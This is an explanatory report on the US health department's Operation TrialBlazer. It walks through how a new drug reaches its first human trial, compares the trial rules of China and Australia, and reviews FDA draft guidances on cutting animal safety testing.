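# Operation TrialBlazer, the US health department's plan to speed up clinical trials

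## How a new drug reaches its first test in people

Operation TrialBlazer is a plan by the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) to get promising drugs into their first human trials faster and to bring early trials back from other countries. Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, launched it on 22 June 2026. HHS said in the announcement that a growing share of early research had moved overseas, and Kennedy said "we have built a system that drives too much clinical research overseas."

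Several parts of the department share the work. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether a new drug may be tested in people and, years later, whether it may be sold. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) pays for medical research and supports networks of hospitals and universities that run trials. The Advanced Research Projects Agency for Health (ARPA-H) funds high-risk research programmes, including one on computer models that predict a drug's toxicity. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) certifies electronic health record software, which nearly all US hospitals use. The Office of Inspector General protects federal health programmes against fraud, and its exceptions to the anti-kickback law affect what a company may pay people who join a trial. The department argues in its launch roadmap, *Operation Trialblazer* (2026), that it has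 unusual leverage because it both regulates and funds early trials.

### Before the application

A company of fifteen people might have a single drug, a tablet for inflammatory bowel disease. Once it plans a trial, the company becomes a sponsor, the person or body that starts a trial and takes responsibility for it. A doctor called the investigator normally gives participants the drug, usually at a hospital. A company this small will probably hire a contract research organisation (CRO), a firm that runs trials or parts of them. eCFR's *Part 312—Investigational New Drug Application* (1987), the federal rules on experimental drugs, lets the sponsor transfer any of its duties to a CRO in writing. Any duty the document leaves out stays with the sponsor, and FDA can act directly against a CRO that neglects a duty it took on.

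Testing starts in cells and animals. According to FDA's *Investigational New Drug Application (IND)* (2026), the sponsor's main aim is to learn whether the drug is reasonably safe for a first use in humans and active enough to justify developing it. Toxicologists give animals rising doses to see which organs are harmed and at what dose, and the company uses the results to choose a cautious starting dose for people. HHS notes that the toxicity data for small molecules such as this tablet have historically come from two animal species. The length of the animal studies depends on the length of the planned trial, so treating volunteers for six months requires longer animal studies than treating them for two weeks.

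Meanwhile, the company or a manufacturer it hires makes a larger batch of the drug, because the few grams a chemist prepared for the first experiments are not enough for a trial. It turns the batch into tablets and tests whether they contain what they should and remain stable in storage. The animal results are of little use if the tablets differ from the material the animals received.

The company can then ask FDA for an optional pre-IND meeting. FDA (2026) published its final guidance on such meetings in August. The agency has 21 days to respond to the request, and the meeting may take place by video, by telephone, partly in person or only through written answers (Eglovitch, 2026). According to the Food and Drug Law Institute (FDLI, 2017), FDA should schedule the meeting within 60 days of the request. NIH (2023) tells the researchers it funds that the sponsor must send its background papers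 at least 30 days before the meeting and should ask specific questions. In one of NIH's samples, the sponsor asks whether FDA agrees that the planned quality controls will be sufficient for a first study in people.

A sponsor does not have to follow FDA's advice on an investigational new drug application (IND) unless FDA also issues a clinical hold, an order to delay or suspend a trial. But a company with only one drug has good reason to take the advice seriously, because FDA will later decide whether to approve the drug.

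### The application and its three parts

Federal law bars a company from sending a drug across state lines until FDA has approved it for sale. An investigational new drug application (IND) is technically a request for an exemption from that ban. In practice, a sponsor needs one before almost any trial of an unapproved drug, even if the drug never crosses state lines. A playbook from the Bespoke Gene Therapy Consortium (BGTC) sorts an IND's contents into three areas: laboratory and animal studies, manufacturing, and the trial plan.

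The first part, pharmacology and toxicology, must explain why the sponsor concluded that the trial is reasonably safe. It describes what the drug does in the body, how the body absorbs and clears it, and what harm it did in animals and cells. Besides a summary, the sponsor must supply full data tables for each toxicity study that mainly supports the trial's safety, so that FDA's reviewers can check the conclusion. The sponsor must also name the people who judged the results and give their qualifications.

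In the chemistry, manufacturing and controls (CMC) part, the sponsor shows that it knows what is in its tablets and can keep them consistent. The rules call for a description, the manufacturer's name, the production method, limits for quality and purity, and evidence of stability for both the drug substance (the active ingredient) and the drug product (the finished tablet). The detail needed depends on the phase. Under eCFR Part 312, the sponsor of a first trial concentrates on the raw materials and the active ingredient, and final specifications can wait until the end of the whole programme. The stability data can be correspondingly limited for a very short trial. FDA's *Regulatory Flexibilities and Clarifications*, a table prepared for first trials, lists the name, structure and general properties of a small-molecule ingredient as the minimum description.

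The third part is the clinical protocol, the written plan of the trial. It must show that the trial will not expose participants to needless risk. It sets out who may join, how many people will take the drug, how long treatment will last, and how the investigators will choose each dose and what they will measure. For a first trial, most of this can be an outline. Only the elements critical to safety, such as monitoring vital signs and blood chemistry, need full detail. The sponsor also gives the investigators' qualifications, because unqualified investigators could endanger participants even with a sound plan.

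### Thirty days, and the clinical hold

A first trial does not need FDA's approval, but the agency has thirty days to object after it receives the company's IND. If FDA receives the IND on 1 March and the company hears nothing, the IND goes into effect on 31 March and the trial may begin as far as FDA is concerned. FDA may also give the go-ahead sooner.

During those thirty days, the reviewers assess a Phase 1 trial, the earliest kind, mainly for safety. They can impose a clinical hold if the trial would expose people to an unreasonable and significant risk, if the investigators are not qualified, if the brochure describing the drug to investigators is misleading or incomplete, or if the file contains too little information to assess the risks. They can also hold a trial for a life-threatening disease if it excludes men or women of reproductive age because the drug might harm fertility or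 a future child. In later phases, FDA can also stop a trial because its design is clearly unfit for its purpose, but it cannot stop a Phase 1 trial on that ground.

Before imposing a hold, FDA tries to settle the problem with the company, unless patients face immediate and serious danger. If that fails, an official may impose the hold by telephone, for instance on 30 March, and must explain it in writing within thirty days, by 29 April. If the company then repeats a test or lowers a dose and sends a complete response on 1 June, FDA must reply by 1 July. A company can normally start its trial if FDA doesn't respond in time, but a company under a hold must wait for notice from FDA that the hold is lifted, even if FDA misses its deadline.

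Some people thought this too harsh when FDA was writing the rules in the 1980s. One commenter proposed that a hold should take effect only after the sponsor had used up every appeal, except where the safety and rights of participants were at stake. FDA defended the quick hold on the grounds that reviewers have little time to decide whether a study should begin, and that a sponsor can change the study significantly once it is under way.

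### The review board, the hospitals and the first participant

Besides FDA's silence, the company needs approval from an institutional review board (IRB), a committee that protects the people in the trial, before any trial under an IND may begin. Under eCFR's *Part 56—Institutional Review Boards* (1981), an IRB must have at least five members, not all from one profession. At least one member must be mainly concerned with science, at least one with matters outside science, and at least one must have no tie to the institution. A member with a conflict of interest may answer questions but may not take part in the review.

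The board can approve the protocol, require changes or reject it. Before approving it, the members must find that risks are as low as sound research allows and are reasonable given the likely benefits and the knowledge to be gained, and that participants will be selected fairly. They also check how the investigators will seek informed consent, meaning each person's agreement after a proper explanation of the trial, and they review the trial again at least once a year. FDA can put a Phase 1 trial on hold mainly because of danger to participants, while the board must also weigh whether the knowledge is worth the risk. Part 56 sets no deadline for the board's first decision.

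The company must also negotiate a budget and a contract with each hospital. FDA's thirty-day clock does not apply to these private negotiations. Even after the board approves a trial, hospital officials may refuse to host it, though they cannot approve one that the board has rejected. Each investigator signs a statement promising to follow the protocol, supervise the trial personally and report harm, and also discloses financial interests to the sponsor.

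The company then ships its tablets with a label warning that the law limits them to investigational use. A volunteer reads the consent form, asks questions, signs, passes the screening tests and swallows the first dose while staff watch. After that, the company must report to FDA every year. If it decides that the drug poses an unreasonable and significant risk, it must stop the affected trials within five working days.

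### The later phases and two kinds of error

Drug trials usually run in three phases, which may overlap. In Phase 1, investigators generally give the drug to 20 to 80 healthy volunteers or patients, mainly to learn how the body handles it and which side effects appear as the dose rises. In Phase 2, they give it to patients with the disease, usually no more than several hundred, to see whether it works and what its common short-term risks are. In Phase 3, they enrol several hundred to several thousand people to gather the additional evidence on benefits and harms that FDA needs to judge the drug and doctors need to prescribe it. The sponsor then files a marketing application. FDA approves the drug if the application contains substantial evidence that it works and if the benefits justify the risks.

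A trial of whether a drug works can give the wrong result by chance in two ways. The false-positive rate is the chance that a trial of a useless drug will seem to show a benefit. At a rate of 5%, about five in every hundred such trials will do so. (This is different from the share of successful trials that are mistaken, which also depends on how many of the drugs tested really work.) Statistical power is the chance that a trial will detect a real benefit of a given size. With 80% power, about twenty in every hundred trials of a drug that works as well as its sponsor assumed will miss the effect.

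Statistical power rises with the number of participants, and a small benefit takes more people to detect than a large one. A first trial in forty people will therefore provide little evidence of whether the bowel drug works, but that isn't its main purpose. Power matters more for the later trials that NIH funds. HHS acknowledges complaints about small, underpowered studies and wants federal money to go to "adequately powered" ones, but it gives no figure for adequate power.

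### What binds a sponsor and what does not

TrialBlazer's measures differ a good deal in legal force. A law, or statute, is an act of Congress, and only Congress can change it. The ban on shipping unapproved drugs comes from a law, the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. An agency writes a rule, or regulation, under the authority of a law, normally after publishing a proposal and taking comments. The rule binds everyone it covers. Parts 312 and 56 are rules, and FDA's *Phase 1 IND Federal Regulations* lists most of a sponsor's binding duties.

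Guidance explains how FDA thinks a sponsor can satisfy the rules, but a sponsor may satisfy them another way. Draft guidance is a proposed version that is open to comment and not binding, and it can remain a draft for years. Eglovitch notes that the August 2026 guidance on meetings replaced a draft from September 2023. In a request for information (RFI), an agency asks the public for comments before deciding what to do. A pilot tests a new procedure with a limited group of participants while the existing rules stay in force.

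Part 56 already allows hospitals in the same trial to rely on a single ethics board. FDA would need a new rule to require this, and in June HHS said only that the agency was considering one.

FDA's short overview of its contributions to the launch lists three draft guidances, one RFI about a pilot, two web pages and a staffed contact centre. None of these changes what Part 312 or Part 56 requires, but they can still change what a company does, because Part 312 leaves the amount of data in an IND largely to judgement, depending on how new the drug is, what risks it carries and which phase it has reached. If FDA convinces our fifteen-person company that a shorter file will pass, the company can drop the extra studies.

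## Early trials move to China and Australia, 2015 to 2025

Since 2008, FDA has accepted data from foreign trials that ran without an IND, as long as they followed good clinical practice (the international standard for running trials, which includes independent ethics review) and FDA can inspect the sites. A small American company with one tablet for bowel disease can therefore run its first trial in Shanghai or Melbourne and send FDA an IND that already contains human results. In *Maintaining America’s Leadership in Biomedical Innovation*, Bollyky (2026) told a House subcommittee in July that drug developers took advantage of this change because they wanted cheaper trials and large numbers of patients who had not yet received other treatments.

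### How a company starts a trial in China

Approval for a human trial in China once took 501 days and now takes 87, according to ITIF's *China’s Burgeoning Biopharmaceutical Competitiveness Demands a US Response* (2026), a report from a Washington think tank. In 2015 the government started letting foreign companies run multi-country trials in China, and the drug regulator, now called the National Medical Products Administration (NMPA), began clearing a backlog of applications. In 2017 China joined the International Council for Harmonisation, which sets common technical standards for drug trials. A new drug law in December 2019 allowed trials to go ahead if the regulator did not respond to an application. Under the same law, hospitals that run trials only have to register, according to *China’s drug clinical trial institution record-keeping system*.

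According to a guide to the Chinese rules from NIAID, the infectious-disease institute within NIH, our company would first ask for a meeting with the Center for Drug Evaluation, the NMPA's technical reviewers. This meeting is compulsory for chemical and biological drugs, unlike FDA's optional pre-IND meeting, and the reviewers read the protocol beforehand. The company then files its application, and has five days to make any changes to the protocol that the reviewers want. If sixty working days pass without a rejection or a question, the trial has approval. A hospital ethics committee must also approve the trial, but it can work at the same time as the regulator. A foreign company must also file details of the participants' genetic material with the National Health Commission, China's health ministry, and needs a licence to send such samples abroad.

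Sixty working days is twelve weeks. The average review takes about fifty working days, or ten weeks, according to CCFDIE's *Policy Interpretation of the Announcement on Optimizing of the Review and Approval* (2025), which sets out the NMPA's reasoning. The ordinary Chinese review therefore takes more than twice FDA's thirty calendar days.

In September 2025, after a pilot, the NMPA added a faster review route that takes thirty working days. To qualify, a drug must be innovative and also meet another condition, such as having state support, being on a list of drugs for children or rare diseases, or being developed simultaneously in China and other countries. The applicant must show that the lead hospital's ethics committee has at least received the file, and must promise to start the trial within twelve weeks. If a difficult scientific question comes up, the application moves to the sixty-day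 route.

HHS uses this promise to contrast China with the United States. It writes that China requires applicants to commit to starting "within 12 weeks of the application being submitted", which is wrong on two points. The Chinese notice that HHS cites asks for the promise only from applicants who choose the shortcut. On the ordinary route, a company has three years to enrol its first participant before the approval lapses. The twelve weeks also run from approval, not submission. The Center for Drug Evaluation (2025) asks companies to commit to this in a letter, and the pilot had the same rule, according to the law firm Covington's post *China Implementing Pilot Work Program for Expedited Clinical Trial Review and Approval* (2024). A six-week review and a twelve-week start-up add up to eighteen weeks, which is still quick but 50% longer than HHS's figure.

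### Trials that start with a Chinese doctor

The NMPA reviews trials of drugs whose developers want to sell them in China. A hospital doctor can also start an investigator-initiated trial, which aims to answer a clinical question with no plan to register a product. Hong and Yan (2024) write in *The development and challenges of Investigator-Initiated Trials (IITs) in China* that these trials give researchers more flexibility. An American doctor would normally need an IND to run such a trial with an unapproved drug, whereas in China the hospital's own committees review it.

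These trials are common. *Development of clinical trials for non-small cell lung cancer drugs in China* counts 635 of them between 2005 and 2023, compared with 722 company trials, and none of the 635 appeared in the NMPA's registry. HHS writes that in fields such as cell and gene therapy, a Chinese drug can be given to people "if a researcher has an interest and funding." This leaves out the ethics committee, which can refuse a trial. But *Perceptions of clinicians and research ethics boards regarding ethical issues in investigator-initiated* (2024), which draws on interviews, reports slow reviews, a shortage of resources and clinicians with too little awareness of research ethics.

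The Chinese government has since codified the rules for trials of new treatments that act on cells or molecules and that no Chinese hospital yet uses in ordinary care. The State Council of the People's Republic of China's *Regulation on the Administration of Clinical Research on and Clinical Translational Application* (2025), or Order 818, requires laboratory and animal work first. Only a top-grade hospital may run the trial, and nobody may charge participants. The hospital's academic and ethics committees must both approve the plan, and the hospital must file it with the health ministry within five working days. The ministry then has experts assess the trial. It can suspend the trial, and must end it if the experts find a major risk.

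According to the law firm Han Kun (2025), companies as well as hospitals may start studies under Order 818. A company can therefore begin testing a gene therapy in humans without first going to the NMPA. In other respects the order tightens the rules. An observer named Yang told BioPharma Dive that such trials had been in "a bit of the Wild West", and Caixin's *China Moves to Tighten Oversight of Cutting-Edge Biomedical Therapies* (2026) reports that officials drafted further rules in April 2026 because some institutions had been profiting from experimental treatment. Order 818 took effect only in May 2026 and the shortcut dates from September 2025, so neither can explain why trials grew in China over the previous ten years.

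### Notification in Australia

In Australia, an ethics committee does most of the reviewing. Under the Clinical Trial Notification scheme, the sponsor gives the committee its protocol and safety data, and the committee judges the science as well as the ethics. Once the committee and the clinic agree, the sponsor notifies the national drug regulator, the Therapeutic Goods Administration, and can begin. The regulator does not assess the data beforehand, so the committee or its advisers have to spot any warning signs in the animal results. The regulator can still inspect a trial and step in later. Bollyky recommends a version of this scheme for the United States, limited to well-understood types of drug and first trials that add little risk.

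HHS reports that Australian trials can begin less than 70 days after the sponsor submits a final protocol, with regulatory approval in as little as 21 to 28 days and sites ready in 6 to 12 weeks. Those two steps would take 63 to 112 days if done one after the other, so the 70-day figure describes a fast case or one in which the steps overlap. HHS takes its numbers from a white paper by Novotech, a CRO that sells trial services in the region, and the file name is dated July 2016. The numbers may still be right, but the paper's age and commercial purpose make it weak evidence for a national comparison.

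Besides saving companies time, Australia refunded more than 40% of small companies' eligible research spending through its tax system throughout these years. For a company with one drug and no revenue, that refund could matter as much as saving a few weeks, and FDA could not match it by changing its rules.

### How far the balance has shifted

According to HHS, China's share of the world's Phase 1 trials passed the American share for the first time in 2021. In 2024 China also led in trials of all kinds, with over 7,100 registered, or 39% of the global total. The footnote for these figures cites the final report of the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology (NSCEB), which advises Congress. Axios' *China's biotech boom leaves U.S. playing catch-up* (2025) attributes the finding that China had overtaken the United States to GlobalData, a commercial data firm.

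Other counts also show China's share of trials rising, but they differ on how much and when. *From Free Rider to Innovator* (Barwick, Xia and Xia, 2026), a working paper that HHS cites, puts China at under 8% of global trials in 2010 and ahead of the United States by 2020. Bollyky puts China's share of trial starts at about 30% in 2024, up from 1% in 2009. *Beyond GCP* reports 5,215 registrations on the NMPA's platform in 2025.

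Much of the disagreement probably comes from differences in what the registries cover. The NMPA's platform leaves out investigator-initiated trials, while the main American registry lacks Chinese trials listed only in China's national registry. *Regulatory Convergence in Cell and Gene Therapy* reports that by mid-2020 the American registry held 357 Chinese trials of CAR-T, a cancer treatment made from a patient's own immune cells, and that up to 150 more were only on the Chinese registry.

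Most of the growth in China's share of trials came from Chinese firms testing their own drugs at home, which raises the share without taking trials from other countries. SCCEI, a Stanford research centre that summarised the paper by Barwick and colleagues, reports that domestic firms produced 88% of the increase after 2015. The number of novel drugs under development at Chinese companies nearly doubled between 2021 and 2024, to almost 4,400, according to Bollyky. HHS's trial shares therefore measure China's growth well, but they are a poor guide to how many American companies took a first trial abroad.

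American companies can still buy the rights to Chinese drugs. HHS says global companies "spent over $137 billion on licensing China-based assets" in 2025, meaning they bought rights to drugs that Chinese firms had discovered and had often already tested in people. The figure comes from PharmaSource, a trade publication. "Spent" is too strong a word, because totals of this kind normally count the full potential value of the deals, including payments due only if a drug succeeds.

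HHS also warns that Chinese companies' drugs could make up 35% of FDA approvals by 2040 if current trends continue, a projection by the bank Morgan Stanley. Bollyky puts the share at roughly one third for the same year and credits the NSCEB. I would not read much into their agreement, because both forecasts extend well over a decade ahead and most drugs that enter Phase 1 never reach the market.

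### Where the time goes in the United States

HHS's account of delay at home starts when a sponsor asks FDA for a pre-IND meeting and ends when the first participant enrols.

| Stage | Time HHS reports | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Wait for the pre-IND meeting | Up to 60 days | FDA |
| From meeting request to IND, including that wait | 380 days on average | Mostly the sponsor and its contractors; FDA through the data it asks for |
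| FDA's review of the IND | 30 days | FDA |
| Ethics approval and hospital contracts | Up to 13 months | Review boards, hospitals and the sponsor |

Even if every sponsor waited the full 60 days for its meeting, the wait would be less than a sixth of the 380 days. The company spends the rest of the time making its tablets, dosing animals, writing the file and perhaps looking for money. FDA has some influence over this work too. HHS argues that sponsors misunderstand what FDA needs for a first trial and run studies they could have skipped. It expects clearer requirements to save up to 6 to 12 months.

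The 380-day average does not show this, though it may be true. HHS gives no source for the number and reports a range of almost 700 days, which it attributes to differences in drugs and in sponsors' experience. The interval also depends on when a company requests its meeting. A careful company that asks before the animal studies begin will have a longer interval than one that waits until the file is nearly finished, even if both drugs take equally long to develop. To find the avoidable part of the interval, FDA would have to compare the studies sponsors ran with the ones its reviewers needed.

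The 13 months is an upper figure from a journal article published around 2018. The FDA controls little of that time, and talks with hospitals can be slow. In *Navigating the challenges of initiating pediatric device trials*, for example, four American children's hospitals took an average of 64 weeks to go from the company's first contact to the first participant. Budget talks averaged 36 weeks and contract talks 41, with some overlap. But that was a late-stage trial of a device in children, and our company's first trial might need only one clinic and one contract.

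Trials also start slowly outside the United States. *Timelines to initiate a phase III trial across the globe* compares regions in one breast cancer trial, which enrolled patients before China's reforms. Regulatory approval took a median of 31 days in North America and 53 in East Asia and the Pacific, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Across all regions, a further 118 days typically passed between ethics approval and the first patient's enrollment.

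### Other reasons to go abroad

Bollyky told Congress that early trials in China run three to five times faster than in the United States, at a third to a half of the cost. He cites an essay by the China scholar Yanzhong Huang and an article by Scott Gottlieb, a former FDA commissioner, so the figures are closer to informed opinion than to measurements of matched trials. Gardner (2026) writes in *HHS, responding to China's rise, moves to fast-track early drug research* that a Chinese drug can reach its first trial within 18 months of discovery. HHS puts China's speed advantage from discovery to IND at 50% to 70%, citing the consultancy McKinsey and the paper by Barwick and colleagues. Most of the time between discovery and IND is spent in laboratories and factories, before a regulator has an application to review.

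HHS gives little attention to that paper's main result, which concerns an insurance reform. In 2016 the Chinese government began adding new drugs to its national insurance list in exchange for price cuts, which gave their makers a far larger market. Barwick and colleagues attribute 43% of the growth in cancer trials to this reform, 24% to accumulated knowledge and returning talent, and little to other government policies. According to SCCEI's summary, the reform raised revenue from cancer drugs by 500% and trial activity by 86%, while industrial plans such as Made in China 2025 had almost no effect.

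Others disagree about the state's role. NSCEB's *The Future of U.S.–China Biotechnology Competition* (2025) credits trial reforms, government investment funds and close links between research and manufacturing, along with what the commission calls unfair economic practices. Bollyky likewise lists tax holidays, cheap loans and discounted land. These accounts describe what the government did, whereas Barwick and colleagues tried to estimate how much each policy contributed. I find their estimate more informative, but it covers only cancer. Subsidies may also have helped build the laboratories and factories that made later growth possible.

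Faster review did have an effect of its own. *Improving Regulation for Innovation* (Jia, Ma and colleagues, 2023) studied the 2015 reform using data on drugs and firms from 2012 to 2021. Applications for new trials surged in the categories where approval times improved, but the drugs became hardly more innovative. This is the best evidence for HHS's view that companies respond to waiting times, but China achieved the effect by shortening a review that had taken more than a year. FDA's review already takes thirty days, so the United States cannot cut its review time by as much.

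The insurance reform also explains Chinese firms' behaviour better than American firms'. A Boston company that wants a quick safety trial gains nothing from China's insurance list unless it plans to sell there. It may care more about price and speed, or about access to patients. ITIF points to China's vast patient pool and large network of trial centres, and Bollyky to specialised hospitals that can enrol hundreds of people at a single site. A large patient pool matters little for a trial in forty healthy volunteers, but it could decide where a company runs the first trial of a cancer drug or cell therapy, which has to enrol people with a particular disease.

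China's lower costs will probably continue to attract trials even if FDA changes its procedures. Drugs remain cheaper to develop and make in China than in the West, according to Axios' *China's rise threatens the drug world's status quo* (2026). If FDA persuaded our company to drop two unnecessary animal studies, the company would save money and months, but it would still have to pay American prices for the trial itself.

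### Data quality and oversight abroad

A cheap, fast trial is worth little if FDA cannot trust the results. Fan, Liu and colleagues (2022) reviewed earlier studies in *Quality problems of clinical trials in China* and concluded that quality had improved considerably but remained below the global average. Many of the trials in those studies would have predated the latest reforms. Since the end of March 2026, new Chinese drug trials have had to follow current international standards for good clinical practice.

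FDA rarely inspects trials in China in person. Bollyky cites a study of 2,732 inspections of trial conduct between January 2016 and July 2023, of which 2,541 took place in the United States and 20 in China. Twenty is very few for seven and a half years, but the comparison with the United States needs some care. The study covered inspections for marketing applications, which rest mainly on later-phase trials, and Bollyky does not say how many Chinese trials those applications contained. He adds that FDA now inspects fewer trials overall than it did in 2017, and that it is unclear whether the agency has inspected any ethics boards or CROs abroad.

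For drugs close to approval, FDA can ask for more evidence. In 2022 it turned down sintilimab, a cancer drug whose main trials were all in China, and Bollyky notes that the agency's cancer advisers recently rejected another application based on Chinese data alone. FDA has less control over first-in-human trials. Many run in China without an IND, and FDA learns of them only if the sponsor later submits the results. By then the participants have taken the drug, and a clinical hold can no longer protect them.

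## FDA's first steps, December 2025 to May 2026

Between December 2025 and May 2026, FDA published three draft guidances on the safety testing that companies do before they file an IND. Two of them would let sponsors shorten or skip particular animal studies. At the end of April, FDA announced that it had begun receiving results from a cancer trial that was still running. HHS counted the three drafts as progress when it launched TrialBlazer in June.

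### Shorter monkey studies for antibodies

A monoclonal antibody is a large protein made to attach to a particular target in the body, such as a molecule that drives inflammation. Most antibodies act only in humans and other primates, so companies test them in monkeys, and HHS says that developing one antibody may use hundreds of animals. FDA's *Monoclonal Antibodies* (2025) proposes shortening the long monkey studies from six months to three, or in some cases dropping them (Hayes 2025, *FDA guidance would cut back on using monkeys for safety testing*).

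FDA bases the proposal on how antibodies cause harm. A small molecule, such as the tablet for bowel disease, can spread through many tissues and act on unintended targets. The liver may also turn it into new substances, which can differ between species. An antibody reaches fewer tissues, binds its target very selectively and breaks down as other proteins do. Its side effects come mainly from doing too much of what it is supposed to do. A toxicologist who knows where the target occurs in the body and what it does there can therefore predict many of the harms.

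Under the draft, the sponsor adds a weight-of-evidence assessment to the three-month study. In it, the sponsor judges the drug's risks from everything known about the drug: laboratory results, published research on the target, animal data, the record of similar drugs and any results in people. FDA's reviewers decide whether the evidence is enough, with no set score to reach. In exceptional cases, they may still want a six-month study.

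The draft covers only antibodies with a single target and leaves out cancer drugs, antibody fragments, and antibodies that carry another drug. According to RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, commenters told FDA that the same reasoning applies to other products.

### A worked example

HHS says the amount of animal testing a drug needs should depend on two risks. The first depends on who takes the drug. Healthy volunteers get no medical benefit from it, while people with a life-threatening disease and no good treatment may reasonably accept more danger. The second depends on how new the drug and its target are. A new type of drug given to healthy volunteers would need the most animal testing, and a familiar type given to patients with a life-threatening disease and no good treatment would need the least. HHS gives no formula for the cases in between.

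Suppose a company has a new antibody for bowel disease that blocks TNF, an inflammatory protein. Several approved antibodies already block TNF, and doctors know they raise the risk of serious infections, including tuberculosis. The company first checks which animals respond to its drug and finds that it blocks TNF in monkeys but not in mice or rats, so it has to use monkeys. If the drug had worked in rats much as it does in people, FDA might have accepted studies in rats alone.

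The company runs a one-month monkey study and then a short first trial. Previously, it would have run a six-month monkey study before treating patients for many months. Under the draft, it can instead run a three-month study and write an assessment covering what TNF does in the body, the infections seen with the approved drugs, the monkey results, and the side effects and blood levels from its first trial. More monkey data would probably add little about the risk of infection, which the company can manage by screening patients for tuberculosis and watching them closely.

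FDA would not expect even the three-month study if the monkeys' immune systems had started clearing the drug during the first month, because a longer study would mostly have tested animals with little of the drug in their blood. If the antibody had no effect in any animal species, FDA would not expect any animal toxicology studies. The company would then rely on its assessment, in which FDA particularly recommends including a laboratory test for binding to unintended human tissues.

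An antibody against a new target would also qualify for the three-month limit, but its maker would have no approved drugs to cite and perhaps little published research, so FDA would be more likely to find the assessment inadequate.

The example also shows why the change may do little for TrialBlazer's main goal. A short first trial would not have needed the six-month study anyway. Dropping three months of monkey testing saves animals and money, and perhaps time later on, but it does not get the drug to the first volunteer any sooner. The cases in which FDA expects no animal toxicology at all matter more for that.

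### Cancer drugs

Cancer drugs already needed less animal testing. Under international guidelines, three-month studies in one or two species are enough even for a marketing application. FDA's May draft, *Oncology Pharmaceuticals* (2026), goes further for three groups of drugs that the agency knows well. It draws on FDA's own analyses of past toxicity studies and on methods from the COVID-19 pandemic for using fewer monkeys.

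PD-1 and PD-L1 antibodies release a brake on the immune system so that it can attack a tumour. CD3 bispecific antibodies bind two targets, which pulls immune cells towards cancer cells. Antibody-drug conjugates use an antibody to carry a cell-killing drug, the payload, to the tumour.

| Product | Usual long study | FDA's proposal | Main condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-target antibody, not for cancer | Six months, mostly in monkeys | Three months | Weight-of-evidence assessment |
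| PD-1 or PD-L1 antibody for cancer | Three months | No three-month study | Weight-of-evidence assessment |
| CD3 bispecific antibody for cancer | Three months | No three-month study | Weight-of-evidence assessment |
| Antibody-drug conjugate for cancer | Three months | Three months, in rodents only | Well-known payload that causes most of the harm |

For PD-1 and PD-L1 antibodies, a sponsor with a good justification may also keep the animals alive after the one-month study. Toxicologists normally kill them at the end to examine their organs, so a sponsor that keeps them alive loses some information and has to make up for it in the assessment.

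FDA also suggests that sponsors run a three-month study early instead of a one-month study followed by a three-month one. This would use fewer animals, but a company that waited for the longer study before filing its IND could delay its first trial by about two months.

### Methods without animals

New approach methodologies are tests that could reduce or replace animal studies. They include simple tests in cells, computer models, and organ chips, which are small devices that grow living human cells under conditions like those in the body. *General Considerations for the Use of New Approach Methodologies in Drug Development* (2026), FDA's March draft, explains how a sponsor can show that such a test is reliable, but it does not name particular animal studies that sponsors may drop.

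Federal law does not specify exactly which safety tests a sponsor must run, or in which species. Congress made clear in 2022 that data from other methods can support an IND in place of animal studies. A sponsor can therefore use an organ chip without a change in the law, but it must convince FDA's reviewers that the result is meaningful.

FDA recommends that sponsors address four points. For a liver chip, they might look like this:

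- **Context of use.** The sponsor says what decision the test will support, such as how closely doctors should monitor participants' livers.
- **Human relevance.** The chip contains the main kinds of liver cell and does what a liver does, for instance making the blood protein albumin.
- **Technical quality.** The chip gives stable results with new batches of cells and gives the right answer for drugs whose effects are already known. The sponsor also checks that the chip's material does not soak up the drug, which could make a toxic drug look safe.
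- **Fitness for purpose.** Where an established test exists, the sponsor compares the two. It reports how many harmful drugs each one catches and how many harmless drugs each one wrongly flags.

FDA will also consider unvalidated tests as part of the weight of evidence. This gives sponsors more freedom, but a small company cannot easily tell how much such a test will count, so it may run the animal study as well to be safe. HHS blames this kind of caution for delays.

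FDA's *CDER Streamlined Nonclinical Studies and Acceptable New Approach Methodologies (NAMs)*, a public list of accepted shortcuts, shows uneven progress. Laboratory models of human skin and the human cornea can replace animals in irritation tests. For cancer drugs that might disturb the heart's rhythm, sponsors can use heart cells grown from human stem cells instead of an animal study. For seizure risk, FDA says only that such methods "could hypothetically be developed."

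The maker of the bowel tablet gains little from this. The list still includes six months of testing in rodents and nine months in another species for small molecules meant for long-term use. The company can skip a separate single-dose study if it has suitable data from other dosing studies, and it can measure drug levels in animals it is already using. HHS says a single species could be enough in certain cases, but none of the three drafts sets out a general one-species route for small molecules.

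The American Association for Cancer Research (AACR, 2026) called the March draft a meaningful step, while the Physicians Committee (2026), which wants to replace animal tests, urged FDA to revise it.

HHS said in June that FDA planned to finalise all three guidances after considering the comments. In an autumn overview of its work, FDA still described the cancer guidance as a draft. In September the agency issued a rule that replaces references to animal and preclinical testing in its regulations with the broader word "nonclinical". The rule adds no requirements and does not change FDA's standards of evidence. FDA issued it as a direct final rule, which it can withdraw if it receives significant objections, and published a matching proposed rule to use in that case.

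### How well animal tests predict harm

FDA supports its case for change partly by noting that many drugs pass animal toxicity tests but never win approval, mostly because they prove unsafe or ineffective in people (reprinted in American Pharmaceutical Review's *FDA Releases Draft Guidance on Reducing Testing on Non-Human Primates*). This is weak evidence against the tests, because a toxicity study is not meant to show whether a drug works, and the count leaves out drugs that companies abandoned because of toxicity in animals.

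*Concordance of the Toxicity of Pharmaceuticals in Humans and in Animals* (Olson et al., 2000) is a survey of 150 compounds that had caused 221 kinds of harm in people, based on data from drug companies. Animal studies had shown a matching harm in 71% of cases. Studies in rodents alone predicted 43%, and studies in other species alone predicted 63%. Of the matching harms, 94% first appeared in animals within a month of dosing.

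The last figure supports FDA's view that long studies often add little, while the gap between rodents and other species is a reason for caution about dropping the second species. But the survey is old. It also included only drugs that had harmed people, so it cannot show how many useful drugs animal tests wrongly ruled out or how many dangerous ones they stopped.

Tests in monkeys can also miss dangers to people. In 2006 six healthy volunteers in London suffered organ failure after receiving an antibody called TGN1412, although monkeys had tolerated doses 500 times as high. FDA's list of methods now includes a laboratory test for the kind of immune reaction that injured the volunteers.

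The best argument for keeping animal studies is that they can reveal harm nobody thought to look for. A liver chip can detect damage to liver cells but not to the kidneys or brain, and a weight-of-evidence assessment relies on what scientists already know about the target. Some harms, such as damage to a fetus, are also very hard to study safely in a clinical trial. The argument is strongest for new kinds of drug and much weaker for another antibody against a familiar target, and FDA has made roughly the same distinction.

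### Live results from two cancer trials

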